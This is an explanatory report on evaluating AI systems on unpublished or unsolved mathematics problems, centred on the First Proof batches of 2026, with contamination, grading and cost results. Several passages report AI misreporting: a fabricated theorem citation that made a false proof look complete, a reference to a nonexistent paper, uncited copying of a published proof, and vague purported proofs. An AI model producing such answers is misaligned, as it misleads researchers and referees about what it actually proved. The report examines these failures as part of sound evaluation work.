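# Testing AI systems on small open research problems: what they can solve and how to design the test

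## What these tests ask, and why ordinary benchmarks do not answer it

Tests on small open research problems measure whether an AI system can settle a research question whose answer is not public. A researcher supplies a question, the system returns a proof, a construction or a finding, and someone checks it. Many of these tests come from mathematics, where a question often fits on a page and a proof needs no laboratory. A group of mathematicians, mostly at universities, started one such series, First Proof, in February 2026 with ten questions from their own work.

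Halfway through a paper, a mathematician often wants a lemma, an auxiliary statement on the way to the main theorem. These tests can help them decide whether to spend a week on it or give it to an AI system. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) granted that commercial systems already helped with literature searches, error checks and computer code, but they could not tell how the systems fared on research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". This condition matters because an expert who steers the system and throws out its bad ideas may be supplying half of the solution. The test was also confined to the last stage of research, in which somebody has already found the question and the framework for it.

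### A small open research problem

A small open research problem is a self-contained research question whose solution should fill a few pages and take an expert hours to weeks. "Open" means either that the solution's owners are keeping it from the public, and so from the system, until the test is over (a withheld answer), or that nobody is known to have a solution (an unsolved problem). "Small" is a loose limit. First Proof allowed human proofs of roughly five pages in its first batch, eight in its second and twelve in its third, and contributors to the second batch estimated their own effort at several days to four or five months.

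One question from that second batch takes only coin flips to state. Take some coins, each of which lands heads with the same probability p, and give them weights that add up to 1, none of them negative. Flip all the coins and add up the weights of those that land heads. On average the total is p. For which values of p does the total reach that average with probability at least p, whatever the weights? In symbols, with v equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the condition is

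Pr(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p) ≥ p.

A short calculation by hand narrows this down. With three coins of equal weight and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the probability of that, 0.352, is too low. The same three coins rule out every p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal coins rule out every p strictly between 1/2 and 1. Apart from the special values 1/2 and 1, this leaves only the range up to 1/3, where one might suspect that the inequality always holds.

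Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, the ETH Zürich mathematicians who contributed the question, had a proof only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They got it by connecting the coins to an almost forty-year-old conjecture about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. In a statement published with the problem in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they call their observation "a nice note" and suspect that proving the whole range up to 1/3 may be about as hard as the old conjecture. So even when a small problem has a known answer, people can disagree about what counts as solving it.

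### Where exam-style benchmarks fall short

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most mathematical benchmarks have worked like exams, with questions from contests or textbooks, scored by comparing a short final answer with a key.

The trouble with a public answer key is contamination, which means that the answers, or something close to them, were in the system's training data or are within its reach during the run. Language models learn from web text, and past contest problems are on the web with their solutions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new contests as soon as the problems came out, and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, a qualifying exam for the American national olympiad. Coding benchmarks have the same problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard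 coding benchmark. One reason, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was that for some of the tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or the exact details of the problem statement.

One remedy is to keep the problems private, as the research organisation Epoch AI does with nearly all of its FrontierMath benchmark. But outsiders then cannot inspect them, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the problems and solutions.

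Even an uncontaminated exam can mislead if it requires only a final answer, because a system may find that answer by spotting a pattern or trying all the cases. In the coin problem, the pencil work above suggests "p up to 1/3" but proves nothing about that range. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs that people marked by hand, measured the gap between final answers and proofs for the models of that time. Only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 contained a correct proof, although o3 was about as good at final answers as two rivals whose proofs were more often correct.

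Contest problems also differ from research problems in kind. A contest setter picks problems that a gifted student can finish in hours, and the student knows that a solution exists. A researcher doesn't know this, and the statement may be false. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tested the same model on lemmas from preprints posted in the last week of August 2025, and it proved 12.3% of them. The two tests were marked differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

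The models have since improved a great deal on both sides. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), which describes the enlarged MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME and on a comparable university-run contest, so those exams no longer separate the leading models. The same model scored 74% on short-answer questions from recent research papers.

### Where the problems come from

First Proof uses problems that their contributors have solved but not yet published, so the organisers know that a solution exists and roughly how much work it took to find, and the examiners have an answer key. The main difficulty is getting enough problems. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve a few such questions a year, and each can be used only once because the organisers publish it with the results. A contributor's result may also turn out to follow from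 something already in print. While preparing the second batch, the organisers dropped one candidate at its author's request after a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly.

An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, and a correct solution to one is new knowledge. But the examiner has no key to grade with either, and a failure is hard to interpret because the statement may be false or too hard for anyone to solve at present. A problem listed as unsolved may also already have a solution in an old journal. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints, and OpenAI's models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of them. The team did not attempt expert verification. Some of the counterexamples seemed to exploit careless wording. One was a graph with a single vertex, a case that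 whoever posed the conjecture may have forgotten to exclude.

Newly published results are the easiest source of test problems. Peyronnet and his co-authors wrote a program that extracts hundreds of lemmas at a time from a week's preprints, and the source papers supply the proofs. These problems stay new only until developers train the next models on those papers. A system with web access can also look the paper up, which is why MathArena gives models no tools on its short-answer research questions. Extraction also introduces errors, because a lemma usually depends on definitions from earlier pages. When mathematicians reviewed lemmas that a model had classified as self-contained, they confirmed between 75.5% and 96.5% of them, depending on the method. Some questions drawn from new papers may also have answers in older work. Jenne and colleagues cite a check of 20 questions from MathArena's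 collection, in which 30% were potentially answerable from earlier work.

Some tests mix problems that people have already solved with open ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten problems about formulas for constants such as π. The organisers had privately proved eight and left two as open conjectures. A system that fails on one of the eight has missed something that people could do, but we can't conclude this from a failure on either conjecture.

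### Running the test

The meaning of a score depends on what kind of system was tested. A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is an AI model without added software. A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits the work and checks drafts. ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, uses five models from three companies, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). In a one-shot run, the system receives the problem once and returns one answer with no further human input, though a harness may call its models many times before answering.

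The budget is the money, hours or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that a system may use on a problem. On the ten problems of October 2026, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra by itself cost $36, according to First Proof (2026). A researcher with a small grant will care about that difference as much as about the scores.

Organisers influence the result before the test begins by pre-screening, which means trying candidate problems on existing models to decide which to keep. Pre-screening can uncover a forgotten solution, but if organisers also remove every problem that current models can solve, the remaining set is harder than the problems a researcher usually meets. None of the models that contributors tried in April 2026 solved any of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch.

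Systems may also abstain, meaning they decline to answer. The solve rate is the share of attempted problems that a system solves, and abstentions count as failures here. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that *Siege*, a harness from Anthropic, returned nothing on five of the ten problems in October 2026 and got three right. Its solve rate is 30%, although three of the five answers it submitted were correct. A user who has to check every answer might well prefer it to a system that solves four problems and gives wrong answers to the other six.

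### Checking an answer

A proof has no single correct wording, and a problem may have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so an answer key is less useful than in an exam. First Proof relies on referees, human experts who judge each solution as they would for a journal. In the second batch, at least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Nature described that batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Referees can recognise an argument that nobody expected, but they are scarce and make mistakes.

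A verifier is a program that decides whether a proposed answer meets the problem's conditions. It suits problems whose answer is a specific object, such as a set of weights. If a system claims that certain weights break the coin inequality at p = 0.3, a short program can check the claim by going through every outcome, as long as the number of coins is modest. Checking outcomes this way can't prove that the inequality holds for all weights. Similarly, a computer can confirm the Ramanujan formulas to many decimal places, but the reason they hold remains unknown.

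The strictest check for general proofs is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but that is far less work than reading the whole proof. The obstacle in May 2026 was writing the proofs. GPT-5.5 proved 17% of the research statements that MathArena posed in Lean, and some of the proofs might have needed thousands of lines of code.

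A model judge, a language model used to grade answers, is cheap enough for tests with hundreds of problems, but its reliability depends heavily on the task and the model. On the 2026 US olympiad, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, the same score as after human review, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Research proofs are harder to grade. Sorani and colleagues had three models sort written proofs into correct, partial and seriously flawed, and the models agreed with the human verdict 66.2% of the time. In the 2025 round of LemmaBench, experts upheld between 67% and 83% of the judge-accepted proofs they reviewed, so some of the proofs counted as successes in that round were probably invalid.

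### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of October 2026, the best publicly available systems solve most of the small mathematical problems that researchers set them. In First Proof's third batch, with results dated 14 October, the best harness solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, while a system built on a freely downloadable model solved none. The batch was small, however, and people had already solved all ten problems. AI systems solve a smaller share of open problems, and their solutions are checked less completely. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI posed, for which the company claims full or partial solutions from an unreleased model. There is less evidence outside mathematics, and it is more mixed, partly because checking an answer can require running an experiment.

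## First Proof's first batch: ten problems with encrypted answers

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions online and gave anyone until just before midnight on 13 February, Pacific time, to solve them. They had already proved the answers, each in roughly five pages or less, and posted the encrypted proofs the same day, which meant the answers could not be changed later. The questions covered fields from graph theory to stochastic analysis. Most were lemmas from longer papers the contributors had not yet released.

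The team was tired of hearing about AI and mathematics mainly from companies that sell AI. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the eleven, complained in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (Howlett, 2026), a Scientific American article, that most papers on the subject come from those companies: "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement." The eleven took no funding to design or run the test, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it. They asked participants to publish complete transcripts of their exchanges with AI systems but did not require it.

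### From twenty candidates to ten

Over a few weeks, the team tried about 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 Pro, and on GPT-5.2 Pro once OpenAI had released it. They kept a question only if the models found no existing answer that its author didn't know about. The trials also tested the wording, since a model had to restate the question in its own terms from a one-page statement. Each author had to agree to release a human proof of the right length in time, and could contribute only one question.

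None of these conditions is about difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues tested more questions than they needed to find the limit of what the models could solve, but they didn't drop any question for being solved by a model. They don't report results for the ten or so candidates they dropped, so an outsider can't tell whether the final set was harder than the original pool.

Every trial also sent an unpublished question to a company that might later enter the contest. The team switched off the setting that lets a company train on its users' chats, and accepted that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. As the team read the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a chat longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it. The team tried to keep its own proofs private throughout, but the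 companies' servers held the questions and the models' attempts at them. There is no sign that anyone at either company used this material, but OpenAI's 30-day retention period was longer than the contest.

### Problem 6: light sets in a graph

Spielman's own question, the sixth, is one of the easier ones to explain. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Put a number on every vertex. For each edge, take the difference between the numbers at its two ends and square it, then add up the squares over the whole graph. Now choose a set S of vertices and add up only the squares for edges that have both ends in S. For a number ε between 0 and 1, the set is ε-light if this second sum never exceeds ε times the first, whatever numbers we put on the vertices:

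Σ (xᵤ − xᵥ)² over edges inside S ≤ ε · Σ (xᵤ − xᵥ)² over all edges.

Spielman asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε, every graph has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction cε of its vertices.

In a graph with 100 vertices and an edge between every pair, if ε is 0.1, any ten vertices form a light set and no eleven do. The largest light set therefore contains a fraction ε of the vertices. The question is whether every graph has a light set containing at least a fraction cε of its vertices, where c is a fixed positive constant.

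The condition has to hold for every choice of numbers at once, so picking vertices at random, each with probability ε, is not enough. An edge then lies inside S with probability ε², so the inside edges contribute far less than the limit on average, but they can still exceed it for particular choices of numbers. Suppose a single edge is the only link between two halves of the graph. If every vertex in one half gets 0 and every vertex in the other gets 1, that edge contributes the entire sum, so S must not contain both of its ends. A proof has to keep all such edges out of S, and handle less extreme cases, while still keeping enough vertices.

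The team added the authors' comments on the models' attempts to the second version of its paper, dated 17 March. According to Spielman, Gemini's output contained a purported proof that the constant exists. It began with correct statements but became very vague where it should have finished the argument, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could turn the approach into a proof. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's output included a statement that the model could not answer the question, so a reader would at least know that the problem was still open. It also included a correct upper bound, though this is far from an answer: if c exists, it is at most 1/2. A graph with two vertices joined by one edge shows this. For ε just below 1, no light set contains both vertices, so the largest has one. Its size must be at least 2cε, so c can be no more than about 1/2.

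### Two correct answers in the organisers' trials

On 4 and 5 February, the team tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on the final questions. It used two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web, and gave no follow-up hints. The models produced correct solutions to two of the ten problems, the ninth and tenth.

Even this modest figure slightly overstates how well the models did. The authors commented on the best output for each problem, which they could recognise because they knew the answer. On problem 9, some other outputs claimed that the algebraic relations sought by the problem's author, Joe Kileel, do not exist. A mathematician who needed the result would have had to work out which output to believe. Both prompts also revealed that the question had an answer.

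The failures are more informative than the count. In problem 2, Paul Nelson asked for one object that works for a whole family of cases. Some outputs built a different object for each case, which is much easier and has a well-known solution. In problem 3, Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and she ruled out processes defined by the formula for that distribution. The best outputs used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that defines the process by that formula. One output on problem 5 credited the result to a paper that does not exist. One proof for problem 8 came closer to succeeding. Mohammed Abouzaid found its error only after careful reading, and he thought long calculations could repair it.

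### What the web already contained

For three of the ten problems, part of the answer or something close to it was already public. Martin Hairer had once posted a very short proof sketch for problem 1 on his homepage. The sketch didn't help the models much, and GPT's output cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof already existed for problem 9. Kileel, who posed the problem, describes less overlap with earlier work. He and two co-authors published a theorem in 2024 about arrays with three indices, and his question extends it to arrays with four. A model that found and understood that paper would have a head start. The best output came from a run in which the prompt discouraged web search, and its argument differed from Kileel's. The 2024 paper may still have helped, since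 it could have been in the model's training data.

Tamara Kolda, who set problem 10, received an AI solution that was better than her own because it needed less computation. In a guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda explains that she became suspicious because the two models' solutions resembled each other. She searched for a few technical terms and found a 2016 preprint that contained the main idea. Neither model had cited it. The pre-screening was unlikely to catch this, since it could reveal an earlier source only if a model mentioned one.

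Both problems that the public models solved were closely related to published work, so the two successes are weak evidence of original thought. They are stronger evidence of usefulness, because Kolda had not known of the technique and plans to borrow from the AI solution, with the attribution corrected.

### OpenAI's submissions

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time on 14 February, a minute after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of them had "a high chance of being correct". In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, OpenAI stood by its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 but withdrew its claim on problem 2, which it now considered wrong after commentary from the organisers and analysis by others. Several other attempts were still under review.

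OpenAI's five solutions are hard to attribute to a single system because the company used an unreleased model that it was still training during the contest. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that an early version solved problems 9 and 10, and that later versions solved problem 6 and, two days after that, problem 4.

The model had help from OpenAI's staff, who sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts themselves. The company admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

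Whether this breaks the rules depends on the kind of help. The organisers' FAQ said a system should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for isolating the core of the problem. A request to explain a step more fully arguably passes, since journal referees often make such requests. A hint about which strategy to retry is harder to defend, because choosing a strategy is a large part of finding a proof. OpenAI published a set of prompt patterns and examples meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model, but outsiders can't settle the matter from these. A complete transcript would have shown what the staff contributed to each proof.

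### Aletheia's submissions

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a harness built on its Gemini models, and limited human involvement much more strictly. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the problem statements unchanged and ran the outputs through a checking prompt fixed in advance. Nobody gave hints, asked for clarification or edited a proof. They emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the official answers came out, and Abouzaid later confirmed this.

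They claimed to have solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). On the other four, Aletheia either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time. Feng and colleagues had designed it to produce fewer wrong proofs, even if that meant solving fewer problems.

The six, however, combine the results of two versions of Aletheia with different base models, each of which submitted answers to the same six problems. By the experts' majority verdicts, version A was right on four of them and version B on five, including the disputed problem 8. The team then chose its preferred answer to each problem and conceded that it used its own expertise to choose. A user who runs one version once would solve 40% or 50% of the ten problems.

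The team also organised the marking and had at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, assess each problem. A proof counted as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. On problem 8, five of seven experts accepted version B's proof. The seven largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much a journal would let an author leave out. None of them pointed to an error, but most found parts of the argument sketchy.

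Problem 7 is the most impressive item on the list. Shmuel Weinberger, who set it, had presented it as an open problem in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it. Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on it as its developers had seen on any earlier problem. Version A's proof made the fatal error of applying a rule about infinite spaces without the conditions that make it true, a mistake Weinberger's comments warn against. All three experts accepted version B's proof. In June, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) described an AI checking agent that rejected a shortened form of the flawed proof in nine of ten runs. Like the experts, the agent accepted version B's proof, after raising and then dismissing two objections. It can't replace them, though, because it missed the fatal error in one of the ten runs.

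| Problem | Public models in the organisers' trials | OpenAI's position on 20 February | Aletheia, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stochastic analysis | not solved | no claim | no answer |
| 2. Representation theory | not solved | claim withdrawn | correct |
| 3. Algebraic combinatorics | not solved | no claim | no answer |
| 4. Inequality for polynomials | not solved | probably correct | no answer |
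| 5. Algebraic topology | not solved | probably correct | correct |
| 6. Light sets in graphs | not solved | probably correct | no answer |
| 7. Lattices in Lie groups | not solved | no claim | correct |
| 8. Symplectic geometry | not solved | no claim | correct for 5 of 7 experts |
| 9. Tensors | solved | probably correct | correct |
| 10. Numerical linear algebra | solved | probably correct | correct |

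### Why the batch has no single score

AI systems solved two, three, five, six or eight of the ten problems, depending on what one counts. Public models solved two when the organisers tested them. Members of the public, some of whom built their own harnesses, used AI to solve one more, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. If every surviving claim in the table is right, OpenAI and Google together solved eight, all except problems 1 and 3.

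Several things could explain the gap between three and eight. The companies had unreleased models and perhaps better harnesses, and people may have helped in ways that nobody disclosed. The first batch's results can't separate these explanations, because anyone could enter with any system and nobody verified how the answers were produced. *A First Proof Sprint (2026)* documents one amateur entry, in which a person spent about 48 hours directing two copies of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The log is unusual in disclosing the person's part, including prompts and changes of strategy, but it is still hard to say how much of the work to credit to the models.

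The organisers did not grade the entries either. Mathematicians discussed them on an online forum, and Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledged in June that a proof counted as correct once a loose consensus had formed. That consensus took time to form. Howlett reported on 14 February that the outside submissions did not seem to have done much better than the organisers' trials, and that experts were already questioning proofs that had at first looked credible. Some weeks later Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician outside the team, put the combined total at perhaps eight and said that the models had "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

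The organisers' defence is that they never offered a score. Their paper stated from the start that the ten questions were not a benchmark, because there were too few of them and there was no formal grading scheme. It said they hoped to learn how to prompt the systems, what form an answer should take, how to grade it and whether they had missed any contamination. "We are thinking of this as an experiment," Abouzaid told Howlett. "Our goal was to get feedback."

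The defence is fair, because the team made the reservation before any results were in. The same reservation applies to everyone who has since quoted five or six out of ten as a measurement. The team did get its feedback, much of it about how hard the proofs were to check and how little anyone could verify about human help. For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees.

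## First Proof's second and third batches: controlled runs and expert referees

The second batch ran from March to June 2026, with 30 mathematicians as referees. In October the organisers repeated the exercise with longer proofs and a scoring scheme that penalised wrong answers.

By June, First Proof was a non-profit foundation and, unlike in February, accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Abouzaid and colleagues say that the donations help pay for creating the problems and assessing the answers, including modest research funds for the referees, and that none of the money goes to the editors or directors.

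### Choosing the problems

The organisers asked mathematicians for questions that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages that was not yet public. Contributors promised not to discuss their question with an AI system outside a controlled setting, and not to work or consult for an AI company from March to September. An expert then refereed each human proof, and some contributors revised their proofs.

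Before the test, contributors also wrote a statement on what was new in their argument, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was. Without this record, people might call a problem easy just because a machine had solved it. For problem 8, on matroids (abstract models of linear dependence), Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated that a sufficiently advanced system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of verifying clearly that the map worked. No system completed the verification.

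In late April, the contributors tried their candidate problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used a service with zero data retention, so the companies kept no copy of the exchanges. The contributors wanted to know whether a model could understand the problem, and whether a standard method or a closely related published proof would solve it. The organisers dropped two candidates at this stage because of results already in the literature.

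These trials did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model OpenAI later entered, because it was not available with zero data retention. So the final ten were problems that somewhat weaker models had failed to solve in half an hour, and nobody knew in advance how the strongest entrants would do.

### The rules and the runs

Each entrant had to be a harness that called models publicly available on 28 May. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no human input and no limit on tokens. The teams had to let First Proof publish their code, outputs and logs. A single prompt to a single model also counted as a harness, and OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro this way. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes a stricter plan from the meeting where mathematicians wrote the problems, under which everyone would use the same harness.

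Only public models were allowed, which excluded some of the strongest systems. Google's Aletheia could not take part, and Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* also lists the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then unreleased, as absent. The June results therefore show what systems available to a mathematician with enough money could do at the time, but are weak evidence of what the companies' in-house systems could do.

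Three academic teams entered harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro but also called models from Google and Anthropic. The UCLA Moonshot Harness used GPT-5.5 Pro alone, and Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. First Proof started a new rented server for each system, copied in the code and the problems, and shut the server down when the system finished or the 24 hours ran out. The systems could call their models and fetch papers over the internet, but their developers could not access the servers.

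### What counted as a pass

The referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They knew each system only by a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and chose between four verdicts:

- essentially flawless, if they had only stylistic objections;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that an author could readily correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair;
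- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix the error without reading the correction. They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict.

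An answer passed in this batch if it received one of the top two verdicts. Referees gave these verdicts on the mathematics, and some answers that passed were unfit to publish. The referees for problem 7 agreed that UCLA's answer was correct but below publication standards, and it still passed with a verdict of minor revisions.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
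| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Möbius bands | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Weighted coins | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Maps between boxes | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equation | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattices from trees | no answer | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
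| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

### Six or seven?

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The best single system solved six, according to the editors' verdicts. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited it with "six or seven", while 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese summary of Nature's report, gave six.

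The possible seventh is problem 6, where ProofCouncil returned nothing because OpenAI's servers kept sending errors until the harness stopped. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have been rated "essentially flawless", since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. First Proof apparently adopted this view by October, when it described ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June.

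Six is the better count for ProofCouncil, because it delivered six under the rules and a user whose run crashes also gets no proof. There is some case for seven, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry and ProofCouncil has no second attempt on record.

One of the six passes, on Problem 3, is also only a partial answer. In this question about weighted coins, the contributors themselves had proved the inequality only for tiny values of p. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k with k at least 6, but missed the contributors' link to an old conjecture. The referees judged its mathematics correct and new. Neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors proved the inequality for the full range of p up to 1/3.

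Momus's developers reported that a timeout or a similar fault had corrupted at least four calls, so its single pass is weak evidence about its design. Momus was also the only entrant not based on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the effect of its harness can't be separated from that of its model.

### What the extra money bought

The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems. It did better on problem 8 and worse on problem 10, but neither answer passed. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as the plain model. It passed on problems 3 and 5, which the plain model did not, but server errors made it fail problem 6, which the plain model had passed. Problem 4 cost the most, at $951, and ProofCouncil did not find a proof.

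So in June it made sense for most users to try the plain model first, at about $12 a problem, and to consider a harness only for a problem that mattered. Deciding whether to believe the plain model's answer is harder. Its answers to problems 4 and 5 were wrong in ways that were easy to miss.

### Problem 2: a published proof carried over

A Möbius band is made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends, which is impossible if the strip is too short for its width. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that the strip's length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times its width, settling a conjecture from 1977. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands with ratios as close to √3 as they liked, so the bound cannot be improved.

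Schwartz's question for First Proof replaces paper, which bends but does not stretch, with a strip of triangles that must change shape. In each triangle, the edge on the strip's border gets shorter and the two edges that cross the strip get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is again the limit. His theorem about paper doesn't apply directly, so a system had to find its own proof or notice that his article was relevant and adapt its argument.

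To show that the ratio must exceed √3, Schwartz finds two straight segments across the strip whose images in space lie in one plane, at right angles, without crossing. Comparing lengths in the strip with lengths in space then gives the bound. The other half of the proof is a construction of bands with ratios just above √3.

ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all solved the problem by translating Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line and reused its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited the paper. UCLA's answer cited two earlier authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for the second half of its answer, although the first half closely followed his proof. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem as if it covered stretched triangles, which amounts to assuming the result.

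Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his solution could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might work for years. The three passes are evidence of such a student's skill at finding the right paper, understanding it and adapting it to a new setting. In the second half, ProofCouncil added its own construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees. But a mathematician who had never read Schwartz would have thought the main idea was the system's, and might have published it as new. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who submitted such a text would be accused of plagiarism.

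### Problem 4: no proof, and one invented theorem

Larry Guth of MIT asked how the sizes of two four-dimensional boxes, R and S, must be related if a map takes R onto S without increasing the area of any surface inside R. Box R has sides R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄, and box S has sides S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. The map may bend and stretch R, but it must take boundary to boundary and cover S once (technically, have degree 1).

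One fact is easy. A map that never increases area can't increase four-dimensional volume either, so R must have at least as much volume as S. Guth's proposition is stronger. It states that there is a constant k > 0 such that, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these holds:

R₃R₄ > k · S₃S₄, or

R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k · S₁S₂S₃S₄ · √(S₃/S₂).

So if R's shortest side is much shorter than S's, R must have either long enough sides elsewhere or extra volume. If S has sides 1, 1, 100 and 100, the square root is 10, so apart from the constant, R needs ten times the volume of S.

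In his proof, Guth studies rectangles inside S, the parts of R that the map sends to them, and the topology of the space around those parts. The proposition comes from an unpublished paper he worked on as a postdoc, and he estimated that it took him two weeks at a third of his working time.

No system found this idea. ProofCouncil came closest. It made some progress beyond the existing literature, and its answer made clear that the main result remained unproved. UCLA's answer proved a different, weaker theorem. Momus started from two inequalities that fail a simple check. If both boxes double in size, one side of each inequality grows 16-fold and the other 32-fold.

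ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer was the most dangerous. It quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, with a proposition number, and deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented statement was essentially the problem itself. OpenAI's prompt, which included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", may have contributed. All three referees caught the invention, but a reader who didn't look up the reference would have seen a short, tidy proof. Under the June rules, the answer received the same verdict as ProofCouncil's honest partial answer.

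The UCLA group has since claimed a solution from a newer harness called Ansatz, in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Only language models have checked it, and Guth's proof had been public since June. The paper also gives reason to be cautious about such checks. When the AI agents in one version of the harness reviewed their own work, they rejected 3 of 831 claims. A separate AI verifier then rechecked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20.

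### Problem 5: a correct proof by a new route

Imagine a string fixed at both ends. Its shape smooths out the way heat spreads, random noise shakes it everywhere at every moment, and wherever its height is exactly zero, it gets a push upwards. If u is the height, the equation is

∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + noise,

where δ₀ stands for the push, which is infinitely strong at zero and absent everywhere else. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked for a proof or disproof that the string has at most one statistical equilibrium, a distribution of shapes that stays the same over time.

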